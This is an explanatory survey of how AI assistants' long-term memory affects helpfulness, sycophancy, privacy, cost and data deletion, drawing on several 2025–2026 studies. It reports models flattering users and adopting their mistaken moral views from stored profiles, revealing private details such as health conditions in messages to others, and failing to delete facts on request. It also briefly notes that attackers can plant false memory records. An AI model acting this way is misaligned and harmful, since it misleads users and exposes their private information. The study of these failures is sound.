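Using memory well seemed to please people. Satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher in sessions where Luke's reply showed memory of the topic, while accuracy on the direct questions had no relationship with satisfaction. The result comes from only 48 sessions with 16 people, and Luke succeeded in just 11 of those sessions. Under one statistical method, the whole plausible range for the difference was above zero, but another method gave a p-value of 0.08. The successes were also not randomly assigned, so users may have been more satisfied in those sessions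 for other reasons.

When Luke brought up the past unprompted, users continued the topic 30% of the time. In one session the user said good night, and Luke responded by praising how they were coping with their son's illness. The team's judge rated eight recalls as badly timed, and users rated the sessions containing them about half a standard deviation below their usual. Eight cases are too few to establish the size of the harm, but the pattern is plausible because an accurate memory can still interrupt what someone wants to talk about.

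### Combining scattered evidence

A diary companion mostly needs to acknowledge what someone has said. Other requests require the assistant to combine many details from different conversations. If Maya asks for a budget for her first year in Porto, the assistant needs her rent from the contract, her salary from a chat about a job offer, and perhaps a remark about flights home.

*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) uses 1,717 tasks to test whether remembering more serves the user. The tasks cover study help, personal finance, mental wellness, fitness and the analysis of company filings. Language models turned public posts and documents into long conversation histories, then wrote tasks that each drew on several conversations. The researchers kept a task only if two judges agreed that the answer got worse as relevant conversations were removed. They then hid the evidence among misleading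 conversations that used similar words for a different purpose.

A judge compared each answer with one that the model wrote from the relevant conversations alone, which automatically scored 10. The main result rescales the average score s, which runs from 1 to 10, as

(s − 1) / 9 × 100.

Plain retrieval over the original conversations scored about 59 out of 100 with each of three embedding models. Four memory systems scored lower, with A-Mem at 56.0, EverMemOS at 48.4, MemOS at 47.5 and Mem0 at 17.3. Adding a graph of relationships raised Mem0's score only to 18.9, because linking the extracted facts can't restore details lost in extraction.

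Mem0 came last here but gave the best result on the diary moments, which required less detail. A few notes are enough to show that Luke remembers a holiday, whereas a budget needs the exact rent. The task filter also favoured plain retrieval, since it kept the questions on which losing details lowers scores most. Still, the gap between 17 and 59 is probably too wide for the filter to explain all of it.

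Plain retrieval also often failed after finding the evidence. When it found at least 80% of the relevant conversations, 53% of its answers on mental-wellness tasks still contained a clear error or omission, compared with 29% on company filings. To isolate the cause, the team gave three Qwen models all the relevant conversations and added misleading ones. About two misleading conversations lowered each model's score by a quarter, and further ones did less additional damage. Returning more search results is therefore not a safe way to avoid missing something.

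A budget can be organised in several sensible ways, so an answer that made different choices from the reference could lose marks on this scale without being worse. The scores are more useful for ranking systems than for judging how good any one answer was.

### Agreement that a profile produces

The failures above leave users with less help than they could have had, but memory can also make an answer worse than the one the same model would give without it. A stored profile gives a model more to agree with, which can worsen sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users when they should correct them.

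Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students at American colleges, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models ten questions of the form "Was I wrong to do this?", adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

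Without information about the user, the models failed this test between 30% and 73% of the time. The researchers then gave the models either the student's full chat history or a memory profile that a model had distilled from it. The profile raised the failure rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full history raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points for the same models. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the history but not with the profile.

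The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused part of the increase. The students also counted as right or wrong only by the standards of a Reddit forum, whose judgment on eating habits and travel is debatable.

A larger study at Meta avoided some of these problems. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages in which invented users make claims about facts, morals, themselves, their work or AI. They labelled each claim in advance, so that a model could agree with reasonable claims without penalty, and measured how often it failed to challenge claims that needed challenging.

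Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points. Every model got worse, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another user's profile made little difference, and adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The effect therefore comes from information that fits the user, not from a longer prompt.

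The total increase was smaller, at 2.42 points, when those science questions separated the profile from the message. Assistants that put a profile at the start of every conversation may therefore be most agreeable in the first few exchanges, although the study used fixed prompts and did not follow real conversations.

The two studies found effects of very different sizes. Much of the difference may arise because personal advice invites reassurance more than factual claims do, and because the Meta team tested mostly newer models. Developers have since replaced even the newest models in both studies. Still, the variation between models, including the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, suggests that training can remove most of the effect.

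### How a note loses the correction

A profile can do more harm than the conversations it came from. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to the step that extracts memories. The team, at the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a model a related multiple-choice question, giving it either the full conversation or the memories that a commercial system had saved from it. They counted the questions that the model answered correctly without any context but answered with the user's mistake when given the conversation or memories.

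On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken view 5.7% of the time when given the full conversation. The rate rose to 18.1% when it was given memories from Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science and medicine, the rates stayed below 4% in every case. The dataset used for the moral questions left out norms that people had marked as controversial, so the questions were not borderline. Each had two options, so GPT-5.2's 55.7% accuracy with Mem0 was barely better than guessing.

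Suppose Maya says it is fine to mislead a supplier who delivers late, and the assistant objects. A memory extractor designed to save facts about her stores "Maya thinks it's fair to mislead late suppliers" and drops the objection. When the subject comes up again, the model reads her opinion as background information about her, with no counterargument in the prompt.

The experiments fit this account. Mem0's rate barely changed when the assistant in the original conversation criticised the user instead of supporting them (42.1% against 43.7%), while Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, apparently because Zep stored some of what the assistant said. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. The instructions around the memories mattered too. Presenting the original conversation as "memories" raised the rate on moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%, but replacing it with extracted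 memories under a minimal prompt raised it to 27.7%.

When the user had held the correct moral view, memories also turned a wrong answer into a right one in about 87% of cases with Mem0 or MemOS. The model gives weight to stored information about the user, whether or not it is true.

The team tried three changes to Mem0 and measured how each affected recall on a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo. Only the warning lowered it, by one point:

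| Version of Mem0 | Switched to the user's mistaken moral view | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of both sides in place of extracted facts | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and did not reduce recall, so memory does not have to bring the extra agreement. But these summaries cannot replace an old fact, so they would still have Maya living in Leeds. When the assistant's messages were included, Mem0 tended to record the assistant's objection as part of the user's own opinion. Bensal and colleagues recommend saving both views and noting who held each one, but they did not build such a system.

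*OP-Bench* (2026) adds a kind of sycophancy specific to memory, in which an assistant confirms something that the user never told it. If Maya says "you remember I'm allergic to sesame" and the store has no record of it, a good assistant would tell her that and then save the allergy.

### Personal details in the wrong place

Even a true and harmless fact can make an answer worse when it has nothing to do with the question. If Maya asks what to cook for a friend who loves steak, her own diet is a poor guide. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases like this, each with a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories about the user. It also includes 200 cases in which a stored belief could bias an answer that should be objective, and 100 in which the model needed a memory to answer well.

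The median model let irrelevant memories distort its answer in 53% of the first group of cases and deferred to the user's beliefs in 97.8% of the second. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers generated the cases with a search that favoured those that made models fail, and counted a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 misused irrelevant memories in 4% of cases but failed to use a needed memory in 23%, while Claude Opus 4.5 misused irrelevant memories in 18% and failed to use a needed one in only 2%.

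Replacing the user's memories with another user's reduced misuse by a factor of 2 to 12. As in the Meta study, the models tended to misuse details that seemed relevant. They failed most often when education and early experiences could influence the answer to a health question, in at least 61% of those cases.

Passing on only memories that resemble the question reduces misuse, but it can also withhold memories the model needs. Raising the required cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6 reduced the misuse of irrelevant memories from 50% to zero and deference to beliefs from 88% to 14%, but it raised the failure rate on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, misuse fell from 50% to 31% and missed memories rose from 19% to 27%. Deference hardly changed, since a belief about a topic is relevant to questions about that topic.

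Instructions gave a better balance. The researchers used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to its failures. The final prompt instructed the model to separate directly relevant memories from loosely relevant and irrelevant ones, and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. It reduced both kinds of failure while impairing useful recall less than a blunt instruction to ignore memories unless strictly necessary.

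A store could make that distinction before anything reaches the model, by marking "is vegetarian" as a constraint to apply and "thinks it's fair to mislead late suppliers" as an opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest going further and leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which remembered details shaped an answer and letting them turn personalisation down, but they tested neither idea. ChatGPT already shows users which details it used.

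## Cost, separation between users, correction and deletion

ChatGPT can show those details because it stores them as text rather than in weights. This choice also affects what personalisation costs a provider and what users can do when the system gets something wrong.

### Storage for a million users

Salemi and Zamani calculated that one copy of FlanT5-XXL, the 11-billion-weight model in their comparison, takes 45 GB of storage and one rank-8 adapter takes 55 MB. The rank-64 figure below is scaled up from the rank-8 one. The last two rows are assumptions for comparison: 2 MB of saved conversations (roughly 330,000 words) and a 600-word profile.

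| What the provider keeps for each user | One user | One million users |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the model | 45 GB | 45,000 TB |
| A rank-64 adapter | 440 MB | 440 TB |
| A rank-8 adapter | 55 MB | 55 TB |
| Saved conversations | 2 MB | 2 TB |
| A profile summary | 4 KB | 0.004 TB |

These sums rule out a full copy for each user, but 55 TB would fit on a few large hard disks. The storage gap between adapters and text is also smaller in practice, because a searchable store needs embeddings. Splitting the 2 MB of text into 2,000 passages and storing 1,024 four-byte numbers for each adds about 8 MB of embeddings, four times the size of the text.

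Adapters vary a lot in size. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters for seven popular models and found a median rank of 16. The median file for a model with eight billion weights was about 160 MB. Adapters also grow with the model. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts them at around 1% of the model's size, or 2 GB each in its example, so a million of them would take 2,000 TB.

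*Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) shrinks adapters further by moving what many of them have in common into one shared part, leaving 0.85 MB for each adapter. At that size, a million users' adapters would take up 0.85 TB, less than the assumed text. On average, the small adapters recovered 80% to 95% of the performance of much larger ones, but the tests used tasks such as programming problems, not individual people's writing.

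### Training once or reading every time

Salemi and Zamani trained 37,560 adapters, and their experiments used over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs, an older chip used to train and run language models. That is about 16 minutes of GPU time per adapter, which probably overstates the training time because the total also includes their other experiments, such as the retrieval tests.

At 16 minutes each, refreshing the adapters of a million users once would take about 266,000 GPU-hours, or 11 days on a thousand GPUs. Monthly refreshes would occupy around 365 GPUs continuously, and nightly refreshes around 11,000. Changing the base model also requires retraining every adapter, because an adapter fits only the frozen weights it was trained with. Newer chips and fewer passes over the data than the 50 assumed here would lower these figures, and a hypernetwork avoids the per-user training run.

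Updating text takes little computation, but the model has to read the text with every question. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) measured this by connecting several memory systems to the same agent and counting the tokens it used. On LongMemEval, the agent used 344 tokens per question without memory, and the table shows how many more it used with each system.

To compare those tokens with training, the last column uses a speed from the eight-vector study, where a model with eight billion weights processed a 1,024-token prompt in 108 milliseconds. At that speed, a GPU could process about nine million tokens in the 16 minutes that one adapter takes to train.

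| Memory added to the prompt | Extra tokens per question | Questions before reading costs as much as one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's extracted facts | 1,470 | 6,200 |
| Conversation turns found by MilaMem, the team's own prototype | 3,810 | 2,400 |
| Whole sessions found by HippoRAG 2 | 6,190 | 1,470 |
| Recent history, up to a fixed limit | 127,000 | 72 |

This is a rough estimate that mixes different models and hardware, and servers read prompts more efficiently when they process many at once, but the gaps are large. At ten questions a day, an adapter would break even with Mem0 after about 20 months, with MilaMem after eight months and with the recent history after one week. It would therefore have to stay current for most of a year to break even with a few retrieved records, but could do so quickly against a long history in every prompt.

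Memory systems also use computing power to write their records. Mem0 took 813 seconds per LongMemEval question and HippoRAG 2 took 1,533, mostly to process the stored conversations, while the recent-history method took under three. These are elapsed times, which include waiting for replies from outside models, so they aren't comparable with GPU time. Once the stored conversations have been processed, a memory system only has to process new ones, whereas retraining an adapter from scratch covers the whole history again.

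### Running many people's adapters at once

An adapter adds no text to the prompt, but it adds a little computation for every token. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that servers keep this efficient by computing the frozen model's part for a whole batch of requests together, then computing each request's adapter part separately and adding it to the result. Maya and another user can therefore share a batch while using different adapters.

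GPU memory is the harder problem. Adapters compete for space with the saved computations of conversations in progress, and a user whose adapter isn't loaded has to wait for it. To save time, servers normally process a product's standard instructions once and reuse the result for everyone. Kliukovkin points out that a result computed under one adapter is generally invalid under another, so with per-user adapters the server would have to process those instructions again for each person. Nine of the 62 adapter-serving systems in Kliukovkin's review try to reuse saved computations, but nearly all nine either accept approximate results or require specially trained adapters.

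Most systems in that review were tested with far fewer adapters than a consumer assistant would need. Among the 47 that report the number, the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only ten systems reported any run with 1,000 or more. Their speed claims also can't be ranked against each other. Twenty-seven papers compared their systems with vLLM, a widely used open-source server, but they set it up in at least five different ways, and the reported gains ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times.

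*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 3.02 times the request throughput of vLLM's multi-adapter mode. The method drops each request's adapter partway through the answer and lets the plain model finish, which lowered accuracy by 2.89% on average. According to Kliukovkin, the largest gain came with 128 adapters made from only four trained ones, and with four adapters the speed-up was 4% to 12%. Dropping an adapter early seems risky for Maya's emails because the sign-off comes last.

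*MinT* (2026), from the developer Mind Lab, reports the largest test. Its system created a million adapter versions and checked a sample of 256. Each server keeps a small working set of adapters in memory and fetches others from shared storage on request. Loading a new adapter could slow the service for other users, so the system loads it in the background before making it available. The test shows that a provider can store and find a million adapters, but it did not simulate a million people chatting.

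Real traffic from personal adapters would probably be harder to serve than the tests suggest. Kliukovkin describes one company's system in which the five most popular of more than a thousand adapters received over 70% of requests, so keeping a few in memory was enough for most requests. Only Maya would use Maya's adapter, so with a million users who each ask a few questions a day, no small group of adapters would cover most requests, and a server might have to load one for nearly every new conversation. Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that identifies the adapter used, so outside researchers can't test this on real traffic.

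### What keeps one user's data from another

Salemi and Zamani argue that weights shared by all users can't keep one person's facts from the others, and that the same problem affects pools of adapters trained on several people's data. They don't measure how often such leaks happen. Hypernetworks raise the same concern, since they learn from many users before they generate an adapter for one.

With a per-user adapter or store, separation depends on software outside the model. The server must load the right adapter, or the search must cover only the right person's records, and a bug can break either step. If all users' data sits in one index, a single missing filter could expose everyone's records, so a separate database for each person is safer. Engineers can test for these mistakes and log every access, but they have no comparable check for a fact stored in shared weights.

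A provider can also undo this separation by training later models on users' chats, as OpenAI may when a user leaves the relevant setting on. Details from a private store can then end up in weights that all users share.

Separation becomes harder when people want to share some of their information. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that worked for several users at once. Adding a memory with private and shared parts raised the completeness of their work by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. It also raised the rate of visibility violations, in which information reaches someone who should not see it, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. The ranges reflect how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. If Maya's pharmacy gave its staff one assistant with a shared memory, filtering records by user would not be enough, because the software would have to decide who may see each one.

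### Leaks within one person's life

Even perfect separation between users would not stop an assistant from including something a user meant only for the assistant in a message to someone else. Suppose Maya asks in July about the side effects of her new epilepsy medicine. In September she asks for an email to her manager about swapping a shift, and the draft mentions her epilepsy.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) uses a similar example, in which medical details shared for health advice turn up in an email to a colleague. It applies contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where a person shared it. Under this theory, the email can violate Maya's privacy even if the company holds the information lawfully and with her consent.

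*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reveal remembered details inappropriately. Models were given the memories of ten invented people, with an average of 147 personal details each, and asked to write messages to recipients such as landlords, employers and doctors. A detail counted as a violation if the model ever revealed it in a message where it didn't belong. With five attempts at each task, violation rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. But GPT-4o also included only 43.9% of the details that the messages needed.

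Because the measure counts a detail as leaked after a single slip, the rate grows with use. For GPT-5 it was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times. If a model reveals a detail with probability p in each message, the chance of at least one leak in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each message independently has a 2% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 40 messages is about 55%. A leak rate that looks small in a single test could therefore expose a lot of data over a year.

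The researchers had GPT-5 decide which details were appropriate, playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and kept only the cases where all three agreed. This removed borderline cases but may have favoured GPT-5 in the results.

Goel and colleagues ran a similar test on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The agent wrote 729 messages using different memory systems. Another model judged whether each message was helpful and whether it revealed anything it should not have.

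| Memory | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Recent history in the prompt | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with a recall policy | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Without a recall policy, every memory system produced fewer messages that were both helpful and discreet than the agent with no memory. Under the policy, a second model checked each retrieved record and passed on sensitive ones only when the task clearly required them. This nearly halved the leaks and lowered helpfulness by about five points. The invented records were full of sensitive details, so real users would probably see fewer leaks, but the filter should still help.

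Training a model to judge what fits each context can also help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model trained this way had a violation rate below 5% on CIMemories after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model. Fine-tuning for other purposes can have the opposite effect. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model tuned to be more helpful may start volunteering private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

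A per-user adapter offers less protection here because software can leave a record out of the prompt but can't hold back a single fact that an adapter has learned. Maya could have one adapter trained on her work messages and another trained on her home messages. None of these studies measured leaks from per-user adapters, so it isn't clear how often one would reveal a detail in the wrong context.

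Disabled users interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) found that needs they had mentioned for one task came up again in others, and some kept separate accounts to prevent this. They were more willing to accept the reuse of an old disclosure when it was relevant to the current task and when the assistant gave its source. A memory system could apply both conditions if it recorded the source of each fact.

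### Correcting and deleting stored text

Maya now lives in the European Union, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an assistant that stores her old address. Under Article 16, people can have a company correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay and complete any incomplete data. Under Article 17, they can have data erased on grounds such as the company no longer needing it, or their withdrawing consent when the company has no other legal basis for using it. There are exceptions, such as for data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

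Loomba and Leong (2026), of the law firm ZwillGen, apply the rules to assistants in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*. They argue that saved memories usually sit in storage that a company can search by person, so the company may have to treat them like an ordinary customer database, with duties to provide access, correct mistakes and delete records. They add that California's privacy law counts inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so a note that Maya prefers quiet restaurants could be covered even if she never said so.

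In principle, a fact stored as text is easy to correct or delete, because someone can find the line and change or remove it, but assistants often fail when asked to do this. Goel and colleagues asked agents to forget one fact and change another in each of 100 scenarios, and gave credit only if the agent had known the fact beforehand. MilaMem carried out 47% of the deletions and Letta 19%, while the other systems carried out none. No system made more than 3.7% of the edits.

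Those figures make the products look worse than they are. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the test didn't give the agent that function, and HippoRAG 2 deletes only text that matches exactly. The edit test was also strict, because an agent failed if it mentioned both the old and the new version, even though "you moved from Leeds to Porto" might be a good answer. The results are still a good reason to give users a page where they can edit their records directly.

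A user who only asks the assistant what it remembers may not find the mistake. In a separate test, agents scored between 65.9% and 84.0% when they had to report everything stored on a topic, with its source and whether it was still current. Attackers can also plant false records in a memory, and users would have to notice these records before correcting them.

Deleting the visible record may leave other copies. Maya's old address could be in the original conversation, an extracted fact, the embeddings of both, a profile summary and a backup. MilaMem hides deleted records from searches but keeps them in a raw log. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. Its review of 435 works on agents with lasting memory found that researchers had focused more on collecting and retrieving information than on governing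 or discarding it.

Some advice for improving recall makes deletion harder. Keeping raw conversations as well as summaries protects against lost details, but it gives the provider one more place to delete from. A bitemporal store deliberately keeps replaced facts, which suits corrections, but for an erasure it has to remove every version. To erase information reliably, the system needs a link from each summary to its source messages, so that it can rewrite the summary without the deleted ones.

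It is easier not to store the information at all. Under a policy against storing one category of facts, such as health, MilaMem's recall of forbidden facts fell from 100% to at most 15.6%. The filter also discarded some permitted facts, lowering recall of permitted facts from 100% to 84.5%.

### Removing a fact from weights

Training spreads a fact's effect over many weights that also serve other purposes, so nobody can find the fact about Leeds and delete it. No method of machine unlearning, the attempt to remove such effects, yet works reliably for large language models. The experiments on changed facts showed that training on a replacement fact isn't enough to remove the old one. For a model that many users share, the dependable solution is to retrain it without the person's data, which is far too expensive to do for each request.

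Per-user adapters avoid part of this problem. If Maya wants the assistant to forget everything, the provider can delete her adapter file, which may be simpler than tracking down every summary in a memory system. If she wants it to forget only one fact, the provider can remove the messages that mention it and train a new adapter, which takes about 16 GPU-minutes on Salemi and Zamani's figures. To do that, the provider has to keep the rest of her messages as well as the adapter. With a hypernetwork, the provider can correct her profile and generate a new adapter from it. Deleting or replacing an adapter doesn't remove what the hypernetwork learned from the people whose data trained it.

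The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, whatever its format. An adapter stored under Maya's account would very probably count, so a provider could not avoid her correction and deletion requests by storing what it knows about her as model weights.

### Moving to another assistant

In March 2026 Google launched a tool for bringing memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration. The user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which replies with a text summary of what it has stored about the user. The user then pastes the summary into Gemini and clicks a button to add it.

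This works because any model can read text. But the export depends on the old assistant's account of its own memory, so it may leave things out, and it copies any mistakes. Gaertner objects that such a log records what a system decided users meant more than what they said. If ChatGPT had wrongly concluded that Maya was only spending the summer in Porto, Gemini would start with the same error. She can at least read the text and correct it before importing it.

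An adapter can't move this way. Its matrices fit one set of frozen weights, and Mind Lab's system checks that the adapter and weights match before loading it. An adapter made for one company's model would be useless with another's, and usually with the same company's next model. To take her writing style with her, Maya would need her old emails, which a new provider could use to train a new adapter.

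Supporters of adapters reply that running the model and adapter on her own phone would keep her emails away from the provider and let her delete the adapter herself. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) describes a way to run many adapters on one local device by grouping requests that use the same adapter. This could suit a family that shares a home computer.

The reply is right about privacy, but only because the model runs on the phone. A text file of memories would be just as private there. The adapter's own advantage is that it takes up no space in the prompt, which matters more on a phone with little memory. To use a stronger model than her phone can run, Maya has to send something about herself to the company that hosts it. From a text file, she can send only the two lines about her diet and her address, but she would have to send an adapter whole, without being able to read what was in it.
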